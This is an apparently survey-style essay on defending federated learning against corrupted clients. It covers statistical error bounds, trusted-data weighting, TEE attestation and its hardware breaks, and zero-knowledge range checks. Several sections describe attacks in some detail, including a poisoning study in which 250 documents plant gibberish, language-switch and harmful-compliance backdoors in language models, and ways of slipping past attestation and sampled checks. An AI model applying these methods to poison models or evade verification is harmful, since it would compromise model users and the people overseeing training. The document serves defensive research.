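The server loses the benefit of larger clients if it merges all the data and forgets who sent what. Konstantinov and colleagues show that for any learner that does this, some problem with a perfect solution lets an attacker cause an error above

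α / (8(1−α))

again with a probability of more than one in 20. At α = 10% this is 1.4%, and neither N nor n appears in the formula. The attacker in this theorem controls only whole clients chosen in advance, so the learner fails because it has discarded the clients' identities and not because the attacker is unusually strong.

Plain averaging has much the same weakness. If every client takes one training step on all its data, the weighted average of the updates equals the step the server would have taken on the merged dataset. Secure aggregation makes this weakness hard to avoid, because it keeps the server from comparing the clients' updates.

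Yin and colleagues compared plain averaging with the median on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, divided evenly among 40 clients. When two clients flipped their labels, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging but only to 87.2% under the median.

In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) studied a simpler task that makes the value of separate clients easy to see. Each phone sends a server a batch of examples, which the server uses to estimate how often people type various words. They worried that groups of users might manipulate autocorrect, just as others had once made a biography of George W. Bush the top search result for "miserable failure".

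Suppose a server must determine whether people type "morning" after "good" 50% or 55% of the time. If it pools the examples, an adversary who supplies about 5% of them can make the two cases look identical by adding "morning" in the first case and other words in the second.

If the server keeps the phones' reports separate, the adversary now has to add enough fake phones to make two bell curves of counts look the same. With 100 examples per phone, honest phones report "morning" about 50 times in one case and 55 times in the other, give or take five, and the adversary needs about 28% of all phones. With 400 examples per phone, the curves overlap less and the adversary needs about 41%. More phones wouldn't change these percentages, because they would only trace the same curves more precisely.

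Qiao and Valiant prove that however many clients there are, no method can reliably estimate the word frequencies to within a statistical distance of

η + α / (2√(2n))

where η is the largest distance between an honest client's distribution and the one the server wants to learn. With identical honest clients (η = 0), α = 10% and n = 100, this is 0.35 percentage points. For pooled data, Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, give a floor of α/2, or five points.

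Qiao and Valiant also found a method that comes within a constant factor of their floor, but they proved this only for α below 1/900, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of words. Jain and Orlitsky extended the idea to continuous data and to classification, with up to 40% of clients corrupted. Their general method can be extremely slow too, but they give a fast one for sets of a limited number of intervals on a line.

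Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, describe a polynomial-time method for estimating word frequencies with error on the order of α√(log(1/α)/n). The extra factor, √(log(1/α)), is only about 1.5 at α = 10%, and they prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms can't avoid it. They also give a private version that limits how much the result can reveal about any one person's whole batch. It tolerates corrupted clients too, so privacy and robustness don't necessarily conflict.

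### When honest clients differ

More data per client helps because chance differences average out, making honest clients more alike, but lasting differences remain. If phones' word frequencies can differ from the target by two percentage points, Qiao and Valiant's lower bound on the error is 2.35 points with 100 examples per phone and still more than two points with 10,000. Kamath and colleagues' guarantee also worsens by an amount proportional to the lasting difference.

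Part of this floor depends on what the server is trying to learn. That part applies even without an attacker, because the honest clients might all deviate from the target in the same direction. If the target is the average of the honest clients, their differences do harm only when some clients are corrupted. But under Allouah and colleagues' bound, that harm depends on α and on how much the clients differ, and collecting more examples doesn't remove it.

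Extra data can even make Konstantinov and colleagues' filter worse. Suppose rare applicants make up 8% of one honest bank's customers and 14% of another's. With 100 records from each bank, the filter's threshold is large enough to allow for large chance differences, so the filter would probably accept both banks. The threshold shrinks as the banks collect more data, and with 10,000 records each, the filter would treat the six-point difference as a sign of tampering. If few banks resembled each other, it might reject most of the honest ones.

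More records would make it clearer that two banks differ, but not whether the cause is an attack or an unusual set of customers. Raising the threshold for excluding a bank would keep banks with unusual customers, but it would also let attackers distort their data by up to six points.

### Outnumbering the attackers

If the number of corrupted clients stays fixed, adding honest clients reduces both chance error and α. Adding 900 honest clients to the original 100 gives the lowest sum in the table, 0.0042. Because α = f/N, the attack term shrinks as 1/N, while chance error shrinks only as 1/√N. Konstantinov and colleagues note that with a fixed number of corrupted clients, their lower bound matches the usual rate for honest data, up to constants.

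This requires some way of keeping new attackers out, which is much harder in an open system than in a hospital consortium.

The share of bad data also affects the general quality of language models. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known share of the training text and compared the resulting models with models of the same size trained on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share. The exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and during training.

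They prove that if the training objective responds smoothly to the bad data, the power is generally two, so cutting the share of bad data to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. To explain other powers, they analyse a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. For one choice of how common such examples are, the power is 0.6 if the amount of data only keeps pace with the number of parameters, so cutting the share to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about four. If the data are far more plentiful, the power is 1.33 and the same cut would reduce the damage by a factor of about 22.

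### Backdoors and the number of poisoned documents

Diluting the bad data seems to work much less well against backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text, each made of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

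The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 was already enough to noticeably degrade the text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with one that made a model comply with harmful requests. They planted the second backdoor while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean ones hardly reduced it. A consortium that fine-tunes a language model together therefore shouldn't count on honest data to dilute a backdoor.

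These results don't contradict the statistical bounds, which limit errors only on data like that of the honest clients. If a trigger phrase never occurs in honest data, a model that fails whenever the phrase appears can still have zero error on the data the bounds cover. For the same reason, extra clean text does little to counteract the backdoor.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation based on a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can't learn new features, the trigger strength required grows in proportion to 1/√q as the poisoned share q falls. If it can, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only in proportion to 1/q^(1/4). Between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, q fell by a factor of about 22, so the trigger would need to be 4.7 times as strong without feature learning and 2.2 times as strong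 with it. Feature learning therefore makes dilution a weaker defence, but it doesn't explain why a fixed trigger and a fixed number of documents should be enough at any scale.

Souly and colleagues trained every model in one place, on all of the data. In federated learning on phones, the server picks only some of the clients, so adding honest clients can keep corrupted ones from being picked at all. If the server runs 500 rounds with 50 phones each, it fills 25,000 places. A group of 100 corrupted phones will take about 25 of those places in a population of 100,000 phones, but only two or three in a population of a million. The model then sees fewer poisoned examples, and they make up a smaller share of its training data. In a consortium where every member trains in every round, adding honest members doesn't reduce the number of poisoned examples.

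The timing also differs. Souly and colleagues spread the poisoned documents over all of training, whereas a phone that takes part once delivers all its examples in a single round. When they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, implanting the German backdoor took more examples in total, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text also weakened the backdoor. Both findings suggest that a phone with 250 poisoned messages would have less effect than 250 poisoned documents scattered through a training set.

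Other differences favour the attacker. A company that trains a model in one place can search its documents for strange text, but a federated server can't read its clients' data. An attacker who controls a client's software can also enlarge the update it sends, which someone who only supplies documents can't do. The number 250 is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many phones or hospitals an attacker would need.

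### A small trusted dataset

When half or more of the clients are corrupted, comparing them with each other no longer works, but the server can compare each one with data of its own. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give every client i a weight vᵢ and train on the weighted data. The weights add up to one, and the server chooses them to minimize

Σᵢ vᵢ · d(Sᵢ, S_T) + λ · √(Σᵢ vᵢ² / nᵢ)

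Here S_T is the trusted dataset, and d is the same discrepancy as before. The first term penalizes clients whose data differ from the trusted data. The second penalizes relying on too few examples, and λ sets the balance between the two.

For example, suppose three clients have 100 examples each, with discrepancies of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30, and λ is 1. Equal weights give a total of 0.171, while splitting the weight equally between the first two clients gives 0.091. If the third client's discrepancy were only 0.05, equal weights would give 0.088, so its data would be worth including despite its higher discrepancy.

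Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on photos of animals. They gave the learner 500 trusted images and 59 other sources of 500 images each, some of them corrupted. The task was to recognize one of 85 attributes, such as whether an animal is black. They tested each attribute with six kinds of corruption, including shuffled labels and blurred images, for a total of 510 combinations. The table shows the number of combinations in which the method was significantly more accurate than three alternatives.

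| Corrupted sources | Trusted data only | All data merged | Median of separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 59 | 505 | 115 | 179 |
| 30 of 59 | 487 | 370 | 432 |
| 50 of 59 | 442 | 468 | 502 |
| 59 of 59 | 0 | 484 | 497 |

It was never significantly worse than these three. Even with 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, it usually found enough good data among the rest to beat training on the trusted images alone. When every source was corrupted, it did about as well as training on just those images.

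The method doesn't require honest clients to be alike, because it compares each client's data with the server's trusted data. In a second test, Konstantinov and Lampert trained models to classify reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. For each product, the learner had 100 trusted reviews and 100 reviews of every other product. The method's average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all reviews merged. None of these reviews was malicious, but many were about very different products. A hospital with unusual patients would lose influence in the same way if the trusted data came from ordinary patients, so whoever chooses the trusted data also decides whom the model serves.

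The corruptions in these tests were crude, and none was designed to fool the method. A server with only a small trusted dataset can also miss subtle attacks. An error rate measured on 100 examples has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so an attacker can hide distortions of about that size. Trusted data will not reveal a backdoor unless they contain the trigger.

To protect clients' privacy, the server can send each client the trusted data and have it calculate its own discrepancy, but a corrupted client could report a false number. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest secure hardware to ensure the calculation is correct. Alternatively, the server can keep the trusted data and estimate the discrepancy by asking each client for a series of gradients, but a client that controls its software could falsify those too.

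FLTrust, a method designed for federated learning, also uses a small clean dataset and can work when more than half of the data is corrupted. Knowing that one participant is honest doesn't by itself provide this protection. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2021) has an honest machine do most of the training on its own data and correct it with the median or trimmed mean of everyone's gradients. This takes fewer rounds of communication, but the α/√n term remains, and the method still requires that fewer than half of the other machines be corrupted. It uses the honest machine's data to speed up training, but not to decide which machines to trust.

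### Making bad outcomes rarer

More data can also protect against attackers who simulate the rest of the training, because Mahloujifar and colleagues' bound, μ^(1−q), depends on μ, the probability of the bad outcome without an attack. Suppose an ideal model would approve a loan application, but 5% of models trained without an attack would reject it because of chance variation in the data. If the model's score for the applicant follows a bell curve whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, about 3.5 times as much data reduces μ from 5% to 0.1%.

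The attack's guaranteed success then falls from 6.7% to 0.2% at q = 10%, and from 22% to 3.2% at q = 50%. The improvement is large, but at q = 50% the attacker can still make the rejection about 32 times as likely as in an honest run.

More data doesn't always lower μ. If an ideal model would also reject the applicant, extra data makes the rejection more likely. Extra data also doesn't prevent bad outcomes caused by a poorly chosen type of model.

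The bigger problem is that a real attacker may do much better than the bound guarantees. In the earlier example of 100 clients tossing coins, suppose the outcome is bad if at least 54% show heads. This happens in about 24% of honest runs, and ten corrupted clients that always send heads raise the chance to 62%. With 10,000 clients, the chance in an honest run is less than one in a trillion, and the bound guarantees the attacker practically nothing. But if 10% of the clients are again corrupted, they raise the expected share of heads to 55%, and the attack succeeds about 98% of the time.

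Here more data makes the attack more reliable, because it removes the chance variation that sometimes made the attack fail. Lowering α, the fraction of corrupted clients, prevents this. If only ten of the 10,000 clients are corrupted, they raise the expected share of heads from 50% to 50.05%, and the bad outcome remains practically impossible.

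## What would secure processors on the clients' devices prevent?

Secure processors can stop corrupted clients from sending updates that the agreed training program didn't produce. They can't verify that a client's data are true, so an attacker can still run the agreed program on false records. The one published design examined here also lets a client train several times in a round and choose which update to send, although a change to the protocol would largely prevent this. These protections all fail if the attacker can break the hardware, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers broke Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000.

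### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a shared server. Phones and small devices often have Arm's TrustZone.

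Remote attestation lets a distant server check which program ran inside a TEE. The manufacturer first equips each processor with a secret signing key. A training round could then go as follows:

1. The server sends the client the current model and a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TEE measures the training program by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the program changes.
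3. The program trains on the client's data and produces an update.
4. The TEE signs the measurement, the challenge and the update with its secret key.
5. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the measurement matches the agreed program and that the challenge belongs to this round. It discards the update if any check fails.

If an attacker alters the program, its measurement changes. If they alter the update afterwards, the signature no longer matches. If they reuse a report from an earlier round, it contains the wrong challenge.

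Attestation would also let the server enforce limits that a corrupted client could otherwise ignore. The attested program could cap the number of examples, shorten long updates and then add the masks for secure aggregation. The server could then verify that every update obeyed the limits without seeing the individual updates.

If the server accepts only one client per processor, fake clients would also become more expensive, because each would need its own processor. At $25 per phone, controlling 10% of all clients would cost an attacker about $2,800 in a system with 1,000 genuine clients and about $2.8 billion in one with a billion.

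### Sentinel

Large models don't fit into the TEE of a small device. TrustZone may offer only 30 MB of protected memory, while many image and language models take up more than 500 MB (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023, *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*). The Sentinel system therefore trains in ordinary memory and keeps only a recorder inside the TEE (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*).

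The developers add instructions to the training program that report its progress to the recorder. The recorder logs the control flow, meaning the order in which parts of the program call each other and return. An attacker who diverts the program to a malicious training routine changes this order.

An attacker might instead overwrite a value in memory without changing the order, so the recorder also monitors critical variables. Sentinel locks the learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset before training starts. The weights, gradients and losses have to change during training, so the server checks how they changed. For example, it accepts new weights only if they came from a proper training step.

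At the end of the round, the TEE of client i signs

σᵢ = Sign(H(CFᵢ, CVᵢ, Δᵢ, chᵢ))

where H is a hash, CFᵢ is the control flow, CVᵢ is the record of critical variables, Δᵢ is the update and chᵢ is the challenge.

Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead of recording on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Recording added 9% to 20% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. One pass of a small image network over 256 photos took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2. The server needed less than seven milliseconds to check a report, so 5,000 reports would take about half a minute.

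They also simulated 100 clients over 30 rounds. Some clients tried to plant a backdoor by diverting the program or overwriting its results. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 photos when clients held different kinds of photos.

| Defence | Diverted program | Overwritten results |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 38.5% | 67.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 93.0% |
| Krum | 99.9% | 99.9% |
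| FLTrust (uses trusted data) | 28.3% | 26.5% |
| Sentinel | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because every attack in the test broke the program in a way the recorder was built to detect. No client ran the program faithfully on mislabelled pictures. Zhang and colleagues also don't give the share of corrupted clients, which makes the other rows hard to compare with earlier experiments.

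The paper claims that Sentinel did best against attacks meant to lower accuracy, but its own figures contradict this. In one test on CIFAR-10, the median reached 68.5% and Sentinel 67.2%. In another, the paper lists 88.5% for Krum, which is probably a misprint, since it is almost 20 points above every other method.

Sentinel assumes that the attacker breaks in remotely through a software flaw. It trusts the privileged code that controls the device's memory, and it doesn't defend against physical tampering. It therefore doesn't protect against an owner who can replace that code on his own device.

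### What a data poisoner can still do

Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning as well as model poisoning. But locking the dataset only prevents changes after the program has loaded it. If a hospital employee edits patient records the day before, the measurement, the control flow and the signature will all be correct.

Attestation thus limits a model poisoner to poisoning data. If the program also caps each client's data, the overall adversarial share q becomes meaningful again, because every update must come from a known number of examples.

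In theory, limiting adversarial clients to data poisoning improves the model's fit to honest data by at most a constant factor, though it may improve performance on new data by more. The measured gains are often much larger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed at least 50 times as many clients to insert a backdoor through data poisoning as through model poisoning. When Fang and colleagues corrupted 20% of clients, tailored updates ruined digit recognition under the Krum aggregation rule, while flipped labels did it no harm.

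Attestation would help most where simpler defences fail. On a platform with a billion phones, a limit on update length already prevents most of the loss of accuracy, so attestation would mainly help against backdoors. It would help more in a small or open federation, where an attacker can control a large share of the clients.

Attestation would not stop attacks that work through data alone. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, the corrupted clients run the normal training program on harmful examples, so the server would accept all their attestation reports.

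### Hiding the model from the client

An attacker who can inspect the model can design more harmful data. Queyrut and colleagues try to prevent this with Pelta, a system that hides the model's first layers inside the client's trusted execution environment (TEE).

Pelta targets adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. To find the right changes to a picture x, an attacker calculates how the model's loss ℓ depends on each pixel. If u is the output of the first layer, the chain rule gives

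dℓ/dx = (∂u/∂x)ᵀ · dℓ/du

The attacker can use the visible layers to compute dℓ/du, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the protected layers' output u. To get the gradient with respect to the input x, the attacker also needs ∂u/∂x, which the trusted execution environment (TEE) hides. The model that needed the most protected memory used about 15 MB to protect 1.3% of the model.

Queyrut and colleagues attacked models with CIFAR-10 photos that the models had classified correctly. Under a standard attack, one large model's accuracy fell to 1.2% without the shield and 99.2% with it. Under the most sophisticated attack on single models, its accuracy fell to 0% without the shield and 90.6% with it. A smaller network kept 57% of its accuracy under that attack, even with the shield.

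These results probably overstate the protection. The attacker used a random substitute for the hidden layers, but a more determined attacker could train one. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect training to require more computing power and time than most attackers have. They also simulated the TEE by withholding values from the attacker.

More importantly, they tested whether a client could fool a finished model, not whether it could poison a model during training. Their attacker follows the training protocol honestly. They mention poisoning as a danger of letting clients read the model, but many poisoning attacks don't require reading it. An attacker can flip labels without seeing the model, and BadSampler uses the client's own small model to estimate how difficult examples are. Hiding layers would do more to hinder an attacker who simulates the rest of the training, because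 accurate simulations need the current parameters.

Keeping a shared model secret is also harder than preventing forged updates. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that every extra machine holding a secret is another place where it can leak. If 1,000 clients hold the same hidden layers, an attacker can read them by breaking one TEE, but he has to break ten to forge the updates of ten clients.

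An attacker may not even need to open the machine to break a TEE's secrecy. *TDXRay* (2026) presents an attack on Intel TDX that runs entirely in software, provided the attacker controls the host's operating system. The researchers notified Apple, Google, OpenAI and other companies that rely on such hardware to keep people's AI queries private.

### Tracing bad predictions to contributors

A server that can't tell in advance which records are false may still be able to find out afterwards who supplied them. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed for this. Participants encrypt their training data and send them to a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a central server. The TEE decrypts the data and trains the model. Clients only submit data, so they can't re-run any of the computation.

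After training, CalTrain stores four items for each example:

- a fingerprint, which is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for the example
- its label
- the participant who supplied it
- a hash of the original data.

When the model misclassifies an input, an investigator computes the input's fingerprint and looks for the closest fingerprints among training examples with the label the model wrongly gave. The participants who supplied those examples then have to hand over the originals, and the investigator uses the hashes to check whether they swapped in different data.

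Gu and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley if the picture carried a certain mark. For a marked photo of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For a marked photo of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, three of the nine were ordinary pictures of women that were mislabelled as Buckley in the public dataset. Gu and colleagues checked Buckley's 1,000 training images by hand and found that 24.3% were clearly mislabelled and another 26% were no longer available.

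A close fingerprint is therefore a reason to investigate a contributor, but it doesn't prove bad intent. Tracing also does little against the rejection-sampling attack, because that attack uses only genuine examples.

With this protection, training took only 6% to 22% longer, depending on how many layers ran inside the TEE, and accuracy stayed the same. But the records leave the hospital, even if nobody outside the TEE can read them, so CalTrain lacks the main feature of federated learning. A client's own TEE could in principle compute the fingerprints and send only those, though the fingerprints might reveal something about the patients.

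### Training many times within one round

Sentinel's challenge stops a client from reusing an update from an earlier round, but the client could still train ten times in the current round. Each run would follow the agreed program and could use the same challenge, so each would earn a valid report. The client could then send the update that best suits its attack.

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They suggest adding timestamps from a hardware clock, which would help a server enforce a deadline but wouldn't show how many times a client had trained. In their test, one pass over 256 photos took about 18 seconds, so a client that makes five passes each time it trains could train six times in ten minutes. If the updates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of six is on average about 1.3σ from the mean in the direction the attacker wants.

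The server could remove most of this choice by fixing everything that affects the result in the following order:

1. The client commits to its data by sending a hash of the dataset combined with a secret random number. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data but prevents the client from changing them later.
2. The server sends the current model and a random seed.
3. The TEE checks the data against the commitment and takes every random choice, such as the order of the examples, from the seed.
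4. The signed report covers the commitment, the model, the seed and the update.

Once the data and seed are fixed, the client will get the same update however often it trains, provided the arithmetic is repeatable. The client must not choose the seed, and it must commit to its data before seeing the seed. Otherwise, it could try many combinations on an ordinary computer and give the TEE only the best one, and nothing inside the TEE would reveal those trials.

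However, the arithmetic isn't always repeatable. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that different types of graphics card produced different models from the same data, in the same order and with the same random seed, because the cards add numbers in different sequences and round differently. Cards of the same type could produce identical results with the right settings.

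A hardware counter would deal with any remaining variation. The TEE would raise the counter by one before each run and include its value in the signed report, and the server would reject a client whose counter had risen by two since the last round. The increase has to come before training because otherwise the client could cut the power after any unwanted result. The counter also has to be stored where the device's owner can't reset it, which rules out ordinary memory. The server would need to allow for some crashes by honest clients.

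Even then, a client could choose whether to send its single result. Phones often drop out for innocent reasons, so the server can't treat every missing update as an attack. A client that sends only favourable updates gains about 0.4σ per round on average, compared with 1.5σ for one that picks the best of ten. Since σ is usually small, a counter may not be worth the trouble, but a seed from the server adds almost no overhead.

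Committing to data helps more if clients must do it before training starts, because an attacker then can't adapt his data to the model. In the earlier coin-tossing example, clients that sent first gained far less from rejection sampling than clients that sent last, and a commitment in effect makes every client send first. It doesn't help against clients that always send heads. Committing before training suits a hospital with a fixed archive better than a phone that collects new messages every day.

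### When the adversary owns the device

Attestation is reliable only if the processor's key stays secret, and several recent attacks extracted such keys or forged attestation reports without them. All of these attacks targeted server processors like those a hospital or bank might use.

Newer server TEEs made these attacks easier. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that Intel expanded SGX's encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB but dropped some protections that the earlier version for personal computers had, so the processor can no longer verify that the data it reads back from memory are intact and current.

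*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that in September 2025 researchers disclosed WireTap, an attack that extracted a signing key from Intel SGX in less than 45 minutes. Another attack, Battering RAM, made AMD's secure processor certify a tampered virtual machine as genuine, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. Both attacks worked on systems with DDR4, an older type of memory.

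TEE.fail extended the threat to current DDR5 memory a month later. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that had all its security updates. With such a key, an attacker can sign any report on any computer. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running jobs on a graphics card without any protection. Earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

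Other attacks don't require touching the machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that StackWarp lets whoever controls an AMD server run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software attack that forged AMD's attestation reports and worked every time.

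In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed *DDRop*, an attack that makes a processor treat old data in memory as current. On Intel TDX, this was enough to forge attestation reports. A run counter in ordinary memory would also be unsafe, because the attack could make the processor accept an old count. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports the cost of the attack device and the replies from Intel and AMD.

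| Attack | Protection affected | What the attacker needs | Companies' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical access, under $1,000 | Outside the intended protection |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia | Physical access, control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: outside the intended protection, no fix |
| StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Updates for the processor |
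| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and firmware | Firmware updates |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (less severely) | Brief physical access, control of the software, under $200 | Outside the intended protection |

Intel and AMD designed these protections for data centres, where guards and locked doors keep attackers away from the machines. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but in federated learning the attacker may own the device. A dishonest hospital has physical access to its server, controls the software and has unlimited time. If it forges attestation reports, it can send any update, as it could without attestation. Attestation is therefore much better at stopping a remote hacker who has taken over an honest hospital's software than at stopping a dishonest hospital.

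An attacker with a stolen key could also run many fake clients at once. Intel's reports include an identifier for each processor, so the server could counter this by strictly enforcing a limit of one client per processor.

The consortium could require members to train in a guarded data centre, but ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. The Ritual employee notes that a TDX report from his basement could look exactly like one from Google's cloud. Intel has published a standard that lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools to use it weren't available when he wrote. Hospitals would also have to move their records to the data centre, which many joined a federation to avoid.

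An attacker may also be able to divert an encrypted connection to another machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sentinel is less exposed because its signature covers the update, so a client that borrows a report from an honest machine has to send that machine's update with it.

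None of these results directly shows how well the TEEs in phones would resist attack. Opening 100,000 phones one by one would be very laborious for an attacker, but a flaw that could be exploited through software might affect them all.

### Checking the training without special hardware

A server that doesn't trust the clients' processors could have someone else repeat the clients' training. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the trainer saves a hash of the model at regular intervals, and an auditor trains the same model and compares hashes. If the final results differ, the two parties use binary search to find the first point where they disagree. A judge then repeats only the small part of the training that led to that point to see who is right.

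Differences between graphics cards would normally make this impossible, because an honest trainer and an honest auditor would get different hashes. Srivastava and colleagues solve the problem by computing with extra precision and then rounding. When a number is close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. This gave identical models on three types of card.

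The extra work made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is a bigger problem than the slowdown. For ResNet-50, a network with 23 million parameters, the records took up at least 91 MB per training step, so a full run of about 78,000 steps would produce roughly 7 TB.

In federated learning, the auditor would also have to see the client's data. Hospitals might accept this from a regulator, but phone users probably wouldn't. The auditor could do less work by checking only a random sample of updates. If it checked 5% of them, a hospital that cheated in each of 100 rounds would have a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, while a phone that cheated in the only round it joined would have a 95% chance.

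An audit has the same two gaps as attestation. The auditor repeats the training on whatever data the client supplies, even if it is false. The auditor also reuses the trainer's random choices, so a trainer who tried many data orders and kept the best would pass. Srivastava and colleagues discuss a narrower version of the second gap, in which the trainer picks among rounding decisions. They consider it a small risk because rounding changes the model much less than the order of the data does.

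Cryptographic proofs of training can keep the data private and need no auditor, but they are far slower than repeating the training. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a simplified version of VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 images would need about 23 hours to prove one pass over its data. Repeating the training took six seconds per step, or about six minutes per pass.

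Proofs are more practical for simple models. For logistic regression on about 262,000 records, an earlier system needed 72 seconds for training and proof together, excluding some preparation, and the proof was 350 MB. A consortium of hospitals or banks that trains only linear models could probably handle that.

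## Can secure processors stop the server from re-running rounds?

A secure processor (TEE) on the server can't prevent re-running on its own, because the operator can switch it off and restart it from an old saved state. To prevent this, other servers or the clients must keep a record that the operator can't roll back. A TEE can, however, check clients' updates without showing them to the operator, whereas ordinary secure aggregation forces a choice between hiding the updates and inspecting them.

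### Hiding updates or inspecting them

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual updates. Ordinary secure aggregation reveals only their sum to the server, so the server can't apply these methods.

Cryptography offers one way out. In a zero-knowledge proof, a client convinces the server that a hidden number meets some condition without revealing the number. Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022), in *zPROBE*, combine such proofs with a rough median:

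1. The server divides the clients into random groups, for example 50 clients into seven groups.
2. Each group runs secure aggregation, so the server learns the group's average but no single update.
3. For each parameter, the server takes the median of the group averages and sets a range around it.
4. Each client proves that its hidden update lies within the range. It committed to the update in step 2, so it can't change it after learning the range.
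5. The server drops the clients that fail, and the others run secure aggregation once more.

Proving that every parameter is in range would be slow, so the server checks a random sample. If an attacker has pushed 30% of its parameters out of range, 15 checks will catch it about 99.5% of the time, because the chance that all 15 miss is 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.005.

Ghodsi and colleagues tested zPROBE with a quarter of the clients corrupted. The attacks reduced digit recognition to little better than guessing when there was no defence, but zPROBE kept accuracy within 0.6 percentage points of the level without an attack. On CIFAR-10, it kept accuracy within 3 to 7 points. For a small network with 273,000 parameters and 50 clients, each client's computing time rose from 0.23 to 0.46 seconds per round. With 200 clients and an even smaller network, each client needed 1.6 seconds.

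The range can't be narrow, because an honest client has to pass all its checks. If honest values follow a bell curve, a range of two standard deviations either side of the mean would reject about half of the honest clients after 15 checks. An attacker who shifts every parameter by one standard deviation, as in Baruch and colleagues' attack, would therefore usually pass. Ghodsi and colleagues tested a version of that attack, but they also found that larger changes were easier to detect.

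Sampling also works poorly against backdoors that change few parameters, such as Yoo and Kwak's attack on the embedding of one rare word. If 0.1% of the parameters are out of range, 15 checks have only a 1.5% chance of finding one of them. The server would need about 5,300 checks for the same 99.5% certainty, which would take each client nearly 50 seconds at the measured speed of roughly 9 milliseconds per check.

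For phones, a limit on the length of each update may be enough. Ghodsi and colleagues describe an earlier system, RoFL, in which clients prove that they obey such a limit. But RoFL can't handle clients that drop out during a round, as phones often do.

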